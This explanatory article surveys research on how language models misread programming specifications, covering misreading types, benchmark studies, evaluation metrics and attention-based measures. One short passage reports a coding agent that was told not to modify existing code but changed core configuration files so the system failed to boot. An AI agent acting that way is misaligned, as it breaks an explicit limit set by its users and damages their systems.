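# How Language Models Misread Programming Specifications, and How Misreading Is Detected and Measured

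## What a specification says and what a model takes from it

A language model can turn a description in ordinary language into a working program. The description, together with any examples that come with it, is the specification of what the program must do. Sometimes the model writes code for a slightly different task. The program runs and may even be well built, but it does the wrong thing. Researchers have treated this failure as a distinct problem since at least 2023, when *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* proposed that a model check its understanding of a task against the task's test cases before writing any code.

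A constructed example shows how little it takes. Suppose a user asks for a function and gives this specification:

> Return the k largest distinct values in the list, in the order in which they first appear. If there are fewer than k distinct values, return an empty list.

Three misreadings are easy to make. In Reading A, the function counts repeated values separately, as if the word "distinct" were absent. In Reading B, it returns the values in descending order. In Reading C, it returns whatever values exist when there are fewer than k.

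| Input list | k | Correct output | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3 | 2 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| 4, 9, 4, 7, 9, 2 | 3 | 4, 9, 7 | 9, 7, 9 | 9, 7, 4 | 4, 9, 7 |
| 4, 9, 4, 7, 9, 2 | 5 | empty list | 4, 9, 4, 7, 9 | empty list | 4, 9, 7, 2 |

On the first input every reading gives the correct answer. The second exposes A and B, and it takes the third to expose C.

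### From prompt to code

Language models generate text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. A sampling procedure picks a token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the prompt, then the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model emits a special end token or the budget of time and tokens runs out. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At zero, the procedure always picks the most probable token. Higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance, so one prompt can yield several different programs.

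For a specification $S$ and a program made of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_L$, *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) gives the probability of the whole program as a product over its tokens:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_L \mid S) = P(t_1 \mid S) \times P(t_2 \mid S, t_1) \times \cdots \times P(t_L \mid S, t_1, \dots, t_{L-1})$$

The list of conditions to the right of each bar grows by one token at every step. Each new token depends on the specification and also on all the code so far, and the model cannot look ahead: as *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) explains, a position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. (Diffusion models, which fill in many positions at once, are an alternative, but left-to-right generation predominates.)

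Code can therefore miss a requirement because of a single token. In Python, `sorted(set(values), reverse=True)[:k]` picks the right values for the k-largest task, but without `set` the code follows reading A. Returning the result of this familiar line directly produces the other two wrong behaviours, though nothing in the code looks wrong. It follows reading B because the values come out in descending order, and reading C because a Python slice returns whatever items exist when there are fewer than `k`.

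The little evidence available suggests that a model does not always settle on an interpretation of the task before it starts writing code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) looked for cases where a model selects a later token in advance and writes towards it. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, the small model Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. Larger models may well behave differently, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned ahead on a poem task that Gemma-2-2B solved by improvising.

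### Four stages, and why repair often comes too late

Papers on the subject divide the model's work into stages. In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, their paper on the Specine method, Tian and Chen (2026) coin the term "specification misalignment" and distinguish four stages. In perception, the model takes in the specification and what it requires. In planning, it chooses an approach, such as an algorithm or a breakdown into smaller tasks. In implementation, it writes the code. In repair, it uses feedback, such as the messages from a failed test run, to correct that code.

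These are stages of a workflow, and engineers can assign them to different models. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write a plan and another to write the code. In 27 of 44 cross-model pairings, the pair did at least as well as the corresponding single model doing both jobs. The coding model received the original problem along with the plan, so it could still meet a requirement that the planner had dropped. Perception is harder to assign to a separate model, because every model that receives the text has to interpret it.

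Tian and Chen argue that most techniques improve the last three stages and take the first for granted. Under reading B, the plan calls for a descending sort and the code performs it correctly, so a search for bugs finds none. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *BeSpec* that in such a case, better repair only makes the model better at building the wrong thing.

Repair is weak against a misreading when the feedback comes from the same wrong reading or carries too little information to correct it. A typical repair prompt contains the specification, the failed program and the error message. The model had the specification on its first attempt, so the error message is the only new evidence about the task. An undefined-variable error gives no information about the order of the output, but a message that the expected output was 4, 9, 7 and the actual output was 9, 7, 4 contradicts reading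 B, and a capable model may well recover.

The available data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The models repaired about 77% of failures caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong output. On MBPP, they repaired about 63% of wrong-output failures. These failures include ordinary logic errors as well as misreadings, and the models got feedback from the same tests that scored the final program, which is more help than most users can supply.

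*Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that gave two integers and required a loop. The loop had to keep subtracting twice the smaller number from the larger, stopping when the larger was less than twice the smaller or either number reached zero. Qwen3-Coder left out the loop and relied on plain subtraction, and its program ran out of time. Neither a structured reasoning prompt nor a self-repair method fixed the program. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a fundamental misunderstanding that carried through every later step. The missing loop does look like a lost requirement, but the slow subtraction looks more like a poor choice of algorithm. The enriched text that finally worked included advice to use the Euclidean algorithm, which is a hint about the solution and was not part of the original requirement.

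When a model writes its own tests, the tests and the program can share an error. A model that took reading B would write a test expecting 9, 7, 4, and its program would pass. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that used release notes to repair programs after a software platform changed. Test inputs from a separate model let through 17.0% of Qwen3-8B's wrong first attempts, while its own test inputs let through 33.0%. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 8.3% and 33.9%. Chen and colleagues comment that a model that misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. But in a follow-up comparison on the 21 tasks for which every model had produced usable tests, a model's own tests let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, and other models' tests let through 18.7%. The earlier gap may simply reflect weak models writing weak tests,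 whichever model's programs they check. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that bias in self-generated tests made results inconsistent between basic and competition problems.

### Names for the gaps

Papers use the same words for different failures, so the definitions need some care. The table fixes them with the k-largest task.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
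|---|---|---|
| Specification | The text, with any examples, that tells the model what the program must do | The two sentences the user wrote |
| Clause | One separately checkable requirement | "in the order in which they first appear" |
| Reading | The task the model acts on when it writes code | "the k largest distinct values, largest first" |
| Perception gap | A difference between the specification and the reading | First-appearance order has become descending order |
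| Misreading | A perception gap on a clause that is clear enough for a competent reader | A, B and C all qualify |
| Ambiguity | Wording that allows two or more plausible readings | Had the text said only "in order", list order and sorted order would both fit |
| Underspecification | The absence from the text of something the user wants | A user who wants an error for a negative k has not asked for one |
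| Adherence failure | Code that breaks a clause which the model's own restatement of the task gets right | The model writes "return an empty list if there are fewer than k", and its code returns 4, 9, 7, 2 |

Some papers call the reading the "LLM-perceived specification" and the perception gap "specification misalignment".

A model's written reasoning can show that it misread a specification. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examined such reasoning and defined a category for requirements that the prompt describes clearly but the model fails to capture. In one case, the task was to turn fragments of file paths into wildcard patterns and leave existing patterns unchanged, but the model overlooked the second requirement in its reasoning.

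Whether a model has misread a specification can depend on whether examples count as part of it. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, treat input-output examples as one form a specification can take. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for a program that removes "repeating" connections from a graph. That could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first occurrence and deleting the rest. An example in the prompt showed that the first meaning was intended, but all 20 programs they sampled followed the second. The wording alone is ambiguous, but if the example is part of the specification, the model misread it in all 20 programs.

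Another distance lies upstream of the text. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "intent gap" for everything between what a user means and what the program does, and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A model can read a sentence perfectly and still disappoint the person who wrote it. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number. The benchmark's tests wanted the largest integer, which the text never mentions. (Richter and Papadakis call any text with several feasible interpretations underspecified, a category that takes in ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory wording; the table's sense is narrower.)

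Some failures start with the specification itself. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write programs with ChatGPT from deliberately loose task descriptions. Participants who first had to fill in a light template, with fields such as goals, inputs and outputs, produced code that failed 8.7% fewer hidden tests than the code of those with no template. Those who also had to spell out invariants, edge cases, prohibited behaviour and tie-breaking rules cut failures by 47.2%. The hidden tests covered "plausible domain rules" as well as the stated functions, so in many of the original failures the model had to guess a rule that nobody had written down, which is hard to count as misreading.

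### Tests, oracles and Pass@1

Evaluation in this field depends on running programs. A test pairs an input with the correct output, which is supplied by an oracle such as a reference program, a human, or sometimes another model. Supplying correct outputs takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues note that for a hard problem, working out the correct output for a new input can be almost as difficult as solving the problem.

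Public tests come with the task, and the model or the system around it may use them freely. Evaluators hold back the private tests for scoring. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes every private test. For $N$ problems:

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\text{program } i \text{ passes all private tests}]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score belongs to a family. If a model produces $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them are correct, Li and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (this $k$ has nothing to do with the example's) as

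$$\text{Pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

with the average taken over problems. For $k = 1$ the bracket reduces to $c/n$, the plain fraction of correct programs.

Pass@1 gives credit only to a program that passes every test, so it doesn't distinguish a misreading from any other failure, and it can miss a misreading altogether. If the three rows of the first table are the private tests, a program on reading B passes two and a program on reading A passes one, but both score zero, as does a program that crashes on its first line. If the first row is the only private test, all three misreadings score full marks.

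### Evidence for a reading

Every method infers a model's reading of a specification from indirect evidence. Tian and Chen treat a program's failure on tests as a sign of misalignment. Jia and colleagues sample many programs and treat the spread of the programs' behaviour as the model's interpretation. Li and colleagues ask the model questions about the task and examine its answers, while Xu and colleagues compare what candidate programs do with what the specification implies they should do. Other researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the text.

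Each inference can be wrong. Suppose a program for the k-largest task returns 4, 9, 7, 2 when k is 5. The model may have interpreted the last sentence of the specification according to reading C. Or it may have restated the sentence correctly but then relied on a slice that does not enforce it, which is an adherence failure that produces the same output. Failed tests can also have other explanations, including faults in the tests themselves.

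"Perception" is likewise a functional term. A model perceives a clause when the clause affects what the model writes in the appropriate way. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

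## Which parts of a specification get lost, and under what conditions

### Kinds of misreading

Models misread real programming tasks in a few recognisable ways. The simplest is omission, where nothing in the program addresses a stated requirement. In one task from *Are They All Good?*, the program had to write a configuration to a file, and the description included "Create any containing directories as needed." The model's written reasoning covered checking for an existing file, writing the new one and setting its permissions, but didn't mention directories. A program that follows this reasoning fails whenever the target directory doesn't exist yet. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that had to handle local time according to a given time zone. PanGu-α, a small early model, left out the time zone.

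Models can also lose prohibitions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists incidents with coding agents, systems in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps. One agent was told "Do NOT modify any existing code" but changed core configuration files, and the system then failed to boot. The agent may have lost the rule, or it may have registered the rule and broken it, which would be an adherence failure.

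Sometimes the model picks up the requirement but gives one of its words the usual meaning instead of the one the specification sets. In the example for the path-pattern task from *Are They All Good?*, the path fragment `foo.txt` becomes `sh:**/*foo.txt*/**`, while `pp:root/somedir` stays as it is because it already counts as a pattern. In its reasoning, the model treated a string as a pattern only if it contained a wildcard character such as `*`, `?` or `[`, which is a sensible test for patterns in general. But `pp:root/somedir` contains no wildcard, so the model would have changed it to `pp:root/somedir/**`.

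The same reasoning got the output format wrong, turning `foo.txt` into `foo.txt/**` without the `sh:` prefix or the extra wildcards in the example. Models can also get the order of steps wrong. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that evaluated formulas without doing multiplication and division before addition and subtraction.

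A model can also apply a requirement to the wrong part of the software. One model had to make Django, a Python web framework, show a message confirming each successful deletion. The requirement concerned Django's general-purpose deletion pages, but the model planned to change the bulk-delete action in the administration site as well. *Are They All Good?* classifies this as bad planning, though the plan seems to result from misunderstanding what the requirement covered.

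Boundary cases are easy to drop because few inputs trigger them. Chen and colleagues describe a GPT-4 program that failed when its input array was null (no array at all). After they added the sentence "You must consider all possible cases" to the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a program that handled both null and empty arrays. The added sentence contains no information about null arrays, so GPT-4 evidently could have handled them the first time. The failure was a misreading if the original specification covered null inputs; otherwise, the specification was incomplete.

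Finally, a model may solve a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to remove every element that occurs more than once, so that 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. GPT-4 removed only the extra copies, which gives 1, 2, 3. That is what programmers normally mean by removing duplicates, and the function was named `remove_duplicates`. The name outweighed the description. When Chen and colleagues changed the name to `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, GPT-4 wrote the correct program.

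### What annotators found in failed programs

Three studies tried to find out how common each kind of misreading is, which individual cases can't show, by reviewing large numbers of generated programs by hand.

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 2,268 short problems in Python and Java, from multilingual versions of HumanEval and MBPP. They kept the programs that compiled but crashed or failed a test. Four of the researchers compared each one with a corrected version and agreed on what had gone wrong and why. For most of the causes, they tested their explanation by changing the prompt and asking for a new program, and counted it as confirmed if the new program passed every test.

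| Cause | Share | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading wording | 56.19% | Reword the suspect phrase |
| Poor input-output examples | 21.26% | Add examples, or tell the model to consider other valid inputs |
| Wrong knowledge of the programming language | 5.71% | Compare the Python and Java programs for the same problem |
| Overlooked edge case | 4.86% | Tell the model to consider all possible cases |
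| Misleading function name | 4.44% | Rename the function |
| Position of the requirement in the text | 4.12% | Move the overlooked sentence |

It isn't clear what these are percentages of. Chen and colleagues give no total, and the six shares add up to only 96.58%. They published a set of 202 failures with labelled causes, but no whole number out of 202 comes to 56.19%. The percentages in their separate breakdown of 17 types of mistake fit a total of exactly 639, but the shares in the table don't. The safest interpretation is that the researchers blamed wording for somewhat more than half of the failures they analysed. The 56.19% is certainly not a share of all the programs the models wrote.

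It is also not a share of misreadings, as the study's main example shows. The task was to "check if two words have the same characters". The model's program compared how often each character occurred in each word, which is a test for anagrams. The correct program ignores how often characters occur, so "aab" and "ab" have the same characters. Chen and colleagues suspected that the word "same" caused the error. They asked GPT-4 to rephrase the sentence, and it produced "the same set of unique characters". With this wording, the model wrote a program that passed every test.

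The experiment makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation, since the model wrote the correct program once the sentence was reworded. But the original sentence allows both readings and the new one allows only one, so the model may have resolved an ambiguity differently from the person who wrote the tests. The prompts also included input-output examples. If even one example had unequal counts, it would have settled the meaning, and a model that ignored it would have misread the specification.

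The second-largest cause, poor examples, covers tasks where the examples were too few or too unclear to convey the required behaviour or output format. This category has a similar problem, because a program that fits every example but fails a private test may come from a model that ignored the description or from a description that did not specify the behaviour being tested.

Comparing programming languages better separates misreading a specification from lacking programming skill. In one problem, the program had to count the sentences that start with "I", where a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark ends a sentence. The model solved it in Java. In Python, it used much the same approach but called `split` as if it accepted a pattern of several alternative characters, as Java's version does. The model had clearly understood where sentences end, and its error was in how it used Python's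 `split`.

Errors that depend on a sentence's position are the closest to pure failures of reading, because moving a sentence adds no information. In one task, the model had to count the vowels in a word, treating "y" as a vowel only at the end. It misapplied the "y" rule when the rule came after the list of ordinary vowels, but applied it correctly when the researchers moved it before the list. Chen and colleagues found such failures mostly in longer prompts and attribute them to a lack of attention to the overlooked sentence.

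The types of mistake give some idea of which parts of a specification are lost most often. Nearly 30% of the mistakes were wrong or missing conditions, the "if" and "only when" parts of a task. Partial implementations and small mismatches in output format made up 9% each, and mistakes over whether positions count from 0 or 1 made up 2.5%. These categories describe faulty code, though, and a missing condition can come from bad programming as well as from misreading.

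*Are They All Good?* gets closer to how the model read the specification because its annotators examined the reasoning that the model wrote before the code. The study used three reasoning models from around the start of 2025: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each attempted 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a set of real changes to such projects. Of the resulting 1,023 programs, 813 failed, though the abstract counts all 1,023 as failures. Four experienced developers labelled a random sample of 262 failures to establish the categories, and four students labelled the rest.

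The annotators traced 53.6% of the problems in the reasoning to the input, where either the description was unclear or necessary context was missing. In one case, a function had to check whether a particular optimisation module was available, but the prompt never named the module.

Another 40.1% of the problems were traced to the model. Of these, 35.8% (about 14% of all the problems) were misunderstandings of explicit requirements, and 59.7% (about 24% of all the problems) were failures to recognise implicit ones, such as handling unusual inputs or raising an error.

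The distinction between the categories is not very reliable. The paper's example of a missed implicit requirement is the configuration task, but the text included the instruction to create directories, so the case belongs with the explicit requirements. If the annotators sorted other cases the same way, the true share of missed explicit requirements is higher than 14%. Some of the cases they blamed on unclear text are also debatable. One task was to remove a trailing path separator from each string in a list, and the model removed all the trailing separators where the tests expected it to remove one. The annotators called the description unclear, but it uses the singular "character", which favours removing only one.

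The annotators found no case in the CoderEval functions where the reasoning missed key information in the prompt, but such omissions made up 1.9% to 5.9% of each model's problems on the SWE-bench features. Reasoning that conflicted with the prompt was also slightly more common on SWE-bench, at about 15% compared with 12% to 13% on CoderEval. SWE-bench's longer descriptions may give a model more chances to lose something, but its tasks are also much harder. The best model solved 6% of them, compared with 30% of the CoderEval functions.

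Zhang and colleagues reported a much higher figure on the same CoderEval functions. They examined code from six older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and classified 36.66% of the faults as violations of functional requirements. Another 6.86% violated unstated expectations, such as those about security. The difference from 14% is probably due partly to the weaker models and more to the method. Zhang and colleagues compared the generated code with a reference program, so a function that didn't do what the task required counted as a violation even if the model understood the task but wrote bad code.

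### Vague, incomplete and contradictory text

Annotators have to work backwards from a failure to its cause. Another approach is to damage a specification on purpose and see what happens to the code.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP in three ways. The incomplete version leaves out an essential detail, the ambiguous version allows several interpretations, and the contradictory version contains conflicting requirements. Five researchers judged 85% of the new descriptions realistic and found the intended flaw in 93%, then corrected the others by hand. The team then had seven models write programs from each version and scored the programs with the original tests. The table shows Pass@1 on HumanEval, in per cent, for four of the models.

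| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 |

One MBPP task was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was removed, the model wrote a function that expected the area of the base as an input. When the prism was described as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the distance. The contradictory version called for both a numerical output and a textual formula, and the model returned both.

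These drops are large, but they are mostly not evidence of misreading, because the models were tested on the original task without its description. Without the word "triangular", a function that takes the base area is a valid answer to the remaining text, and a careful human programmer might have written it too. The ambiguous prism description was misread, since "stretched across a distance" does convey a third dimension and the model missed it. The scores count both kinds of failure together.

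The results for the contradictory descriptions are harder to interpret. A model that chose between two conflicting requirements at random would satisfy the original about half the time. Scores below 10% suggest that the models usually followed the inserted requirement or, as with the prism, tried to satisfy both.

The experiment is more useful for showing that models still write code when a specification is faulty. On HumanEval, 98% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote from incomplete descriptions ran without crashing, as did 95% of those it wrote from contradictory ones, so a user would have seen no warning of a problem. The proportion that ran but gave wrong answers rose from 24% with the original text to 54% with incomplete text and 89% with contradictory text.

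The models weren't much better at spotting faulty text when asked to. Larbi and colleagues gave each model 300 original and 300 altered descriptions to classify as clear or unclear. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Ambiguous descriptions were the hardest for most models to identify.

### When deleting text helps

HumanEval descriptions average only 231 characters, so if a word is missing, often nothing else in the text can replace it. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compares HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. A LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, a list of constraints, several worked examples and a section on input and output formats, and much of their content overlaps.

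The researchers used GPT-5-mini to make three kinds of edit to each problem. The first deleted a single constraint, the second replaced precise words with vaguer ones and gave functions and variables less informative names, and the third added typing and formatting errors. They ran ten models at temperature zero on 164 HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives the average change in Pass@1, in percentage points.

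| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The two strongest models' scores also fell more on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench when one constraint was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 95.7% to 86.0% on HumanEval and from 51.1% to 49.6% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.3% to 86.6% on HumanEval and from 52.5% to 48.5% on LiveCodeBench.

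Redundancy may explain the difference. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program must find the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" in which no two elements add up to k. The edit removed the words "distinct positive", but a model could recover them from the rest of the text. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum, and the worked examples still showed answers such as 18.

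Another possible reason is that LiveCodeBench is much harder, so the models had fewer correct answers to lose. But deletion also lowered the average score less in relative terms, by about 4% on LiveCodeBench compared with about 16% on HumanEval. Memorisation may also have contributed, because copies of some HumanEval problems appear in training data and changing the text could prevent a model from recognising them.

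Function names mattered a good deal, which fits the `remove_duplicates` case. When the researchers paraphrased the HumanEval descriptions but kept the function names, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3%, slightly higher than with the original text. When they also changed the names, it scored 89.0%. A good name can help a model interpret a vague description or recall a solution, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

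The average score on LiveCodeBench changed little because newly solved problems offset most of the newly failed ones. After one constraint was deleted, the average model failed about 39 problems it had previously solved, but it also solved 29 it had previously failed. With vaguer wording, it lost 43 problems and gained 41. On HumanEval, it lost 24 problems after a deletion and gained only 5.

Akli and colleagues propose that some details in a specification cue a memorised but unsuitable solution. In one problem, the program must find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path through the network. The model instead subtracted the longest single road and got 14, when the answer was 11. After the researchers deleted the line allowing road lengths of up to 10⁹, the model used the correct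 method. They suggest that the large bound, along with a warning about overflow in one of the examples, had steered it towards the wrong formula.

In another problem, a traveller exchanges the currency of each country for that of the next. The model's program for the original wording worked backwards from the last country, so money gained early could not pass along the chain. When "currency" was changed to "resource", the model worked forwards and got the right answer. Akli and colleagues think the financial vocabulary had suggested working in reverse.

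They also classified by hand all 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a line was deleted. In 21, they concluded that the line had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, although its algorithm was sound. In 19, the line had suggested an unsuitable algorithm, and in 9 it had led the model to attempt a faulty optimisation. They found no link between the line and the failure in 4 problems, and attributed the last failure to a memorised template.

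If this is right, a true and relevant detail in a specification can cause a model to misread it. For example, a constraint on input size can make the task look like a different one. The 21 format cases fit the definition of a misreading quite well, since each problem has a section on input format. Choosing an unsuitable algorithm for a task the model has understood is a planning error.

The evidence for these explanations is thin. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's output, and some of the altered programs will be correct by chance. To account for this, Akli and colleagues looked for problems that improved in at least two models, and found 69 with vaguer wording and 27 with deletion. But if each model's improvements were scattered at random over the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 31 problems would improve in at least two models anyway, so the agreement between models is close to chance.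 Akli and colleagues say their study generates hypotheses and does not confirm them.

The same doubt applies to rewording tests like the one on "same characters". If vague rewordings with no particular target fix nearly as many programs as they break, one success after a rewording is weak evidence that the suspect phrase caused the failure. Repeating the test with several paraphrases that leave the phrase unchanged would make the evidence much stronger.

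### When requirements accumulate

A specification can also be complete and clear, but long. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested the effect of adding requirements without changing the program's visible behaviour. Coding agents had to build the server side of a blogging website from scratch. A formal description fixed its 19 operations, such as creating an article or posting a comment, and the exact form of every request and response. The same 291 checks applied to every version.

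At the lowest level, the only further requirement was to use a particular web framework. Higher levels added one or more of three others: organising the code in four layers, with each layer depending only on those below it; storing the data in a particular database; and accessing that database through an object-relational mapper, a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects. This made 80 tasks across eight frameworks. The agents ran on two systems, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed for four of the combinations.

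| System and model | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |

Eight combinations passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level, and their scores were on average 30 points lower at the highest level. GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the losses may be smaller now.

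Agents forgetting rules as the list of instructions grows seems to explain little of this loss in performance. Dente and colleagues wrote separate programs to check that the code used the required layers, database and mapper, and gave a zero to any run that broke one of these rules. If the agents had been forgetting the rules, removing the penalty would have restored much of the lost performance, but it only reduced the average loss from 30 points to 28.

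The kind of requirement also mattered more than the number. Specifying PostgreSQL as the database lowered scores by 19 points on average, SQLite by 14, and the layered structure by 9. Specifying an object-relational mapper lowered them by less than 2 points, even though it also adds a requirement. GPT-5.2 scored higher with the mapper as a third requirement than with only two requirements. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the mapper made the intended way of accessing the data clearer, though each GPT-5.2 score is based on only 12 runs.

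Dente and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next on Mini-SWE-Agent. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 logic errors and agreed with 49 of the labels. About 71% of the failures were logic errors in a server that started and accepted requests, and nearly half of those errors involved incorrect database queries or misuse of the mapper. Only 1% of the failures violated the structural requirements, so the agents mostly used a database as required but often used it incorrectly.

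Some of the logic errors may still be misreadings. Almost 12% of the logic errors were departures from the website's specified behaviour, and another 23% were authentication faults, mainly caused by code that mishandled the prefix before a user's access token. An agent could mishandle the prefix because it wrote a faulty parser, or because it expected a more familiar prefix than the one in the specification.

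## What attention and hidden states show about the model's reading

Since code alone often leaves the model's reading unclear, some researchers examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the specification.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. Layers also pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, the model computes weights for that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the tokens with the largest weights contribute most to the new hidden state. Outsiders can inspect these numbers only if the developer has released the model, so this research uses open models, most of them fairly small.

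### Attention fades as the program grows

Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured how much attention five code models gave to the prompt while solving HumanEval and LiveCodeBench problems. In the last layer, the prompt's share of attention fell as the program grew. A measure of how strongly each token affects the output gave a similar curve. Tian and Zhang call this attention dilution and suggest that it leads models to overlook requirements. Failed programs were also longer than passing ones, averaging 622 against 390 (the paper gives no unit).

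Neither fact shows that a loss of attention caused the errors. The prompt's share falls partly because total attention is fixed and each new token of code takes some of it. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 150-token prompt would get 75% of it after 50 tokens of code and 25% after 450, whether the program was right or wrong. A low share also doesn't mean that the model has lost a requirement. Once the model has written a line that reflects the requirement, it can use that line instead of the prompt when generating later tokens. The evidence would be stronger if, across several programs for the same task, the model had paid less attention to a clause's words when writing the programs that broke it.

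Problem difficulty could instead explain the difference in length, because hard problems need longer programs and cause more failures. Tian and Zhang therefore compared programs within each of LiveCodeBench's three difficulty levels, and the failed ones were still longer. But each level covers a wide range of difficulty. Passing programs had an average length of 475 on medium problems and 400 on hard ones, which suggests that the models mostly solved the hard problems that had short solutions. Misunderstanding a problem may also cause a model to write a long, convoluted program.

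### Measuring the influence of a phrase

Tian and Zhang's method, Selective Prompt Anchoring, strengthens the influence of a chosen part of the prompt. Let $E$ be the input (the prompt and the code so far), and let $f(E)$ be the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. Let $E_{mask}$ be the same input with neutral filler in place of the chosen part, so that the rest of the text keeps its position.

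Now let $F(\omega)$ be the scores the model would give if the phrase had $\omega$ times its normal influence. Running the model twice gives two of these values, $F(1) = f(E)$ and $F(0) = f(E_{mask})$. For other values of $\omega$, Tian and Zhang assume that the scores change along a straight line:

$$F(\omega) \approx F(0) + \omega F'(0), \qquad F'(0) \approx F(1) - F(0)$$

Substituting the two known values gives

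$$F(\omega) \approx \omega \cdot f(E) + (1-\omega) \cdot f(E_{mask}) = f(E) + (\omega - 1)\,[f(E) - f(E_{mask})]$$

The difference in square brackets estimates how much the phrase influences the next token. Setting $\omega$ above 1 adds more of that influence to the original scores.

Suppose a model is solving the k-largest task and the chosen phrase is "in the order in which they first appear". The model is about to choose between a token that leads to sorted output and one that leads to list order. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

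| Next token leads to | Phrase intact | Phrase masked | Difference | Score at ω = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted output | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| List order | 1.8 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

With the phrase intact, sorted output scores slightly higher than list order, even though the phrase shifts the model towards list order. At ω = 1.25, list order scores higher. If the phrase had no influence, both differences would be zero and no value of ω would change the choice.

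The difference is therefore a useful but narrow measure of whether a clause affects the code. It doesn't show that the clause has the right effect, since a model that took "order" to mean sorted order would also produce a large difference. It can also be close to zero for a clause the model has understood, if an example in the prompt conveys the same requirement. It covers one token at a time, whereas deleting the clause and comparing the resulting programs covers the whole task. Tian and Zhang used the difference to improve code, not to diagnose misreadings.

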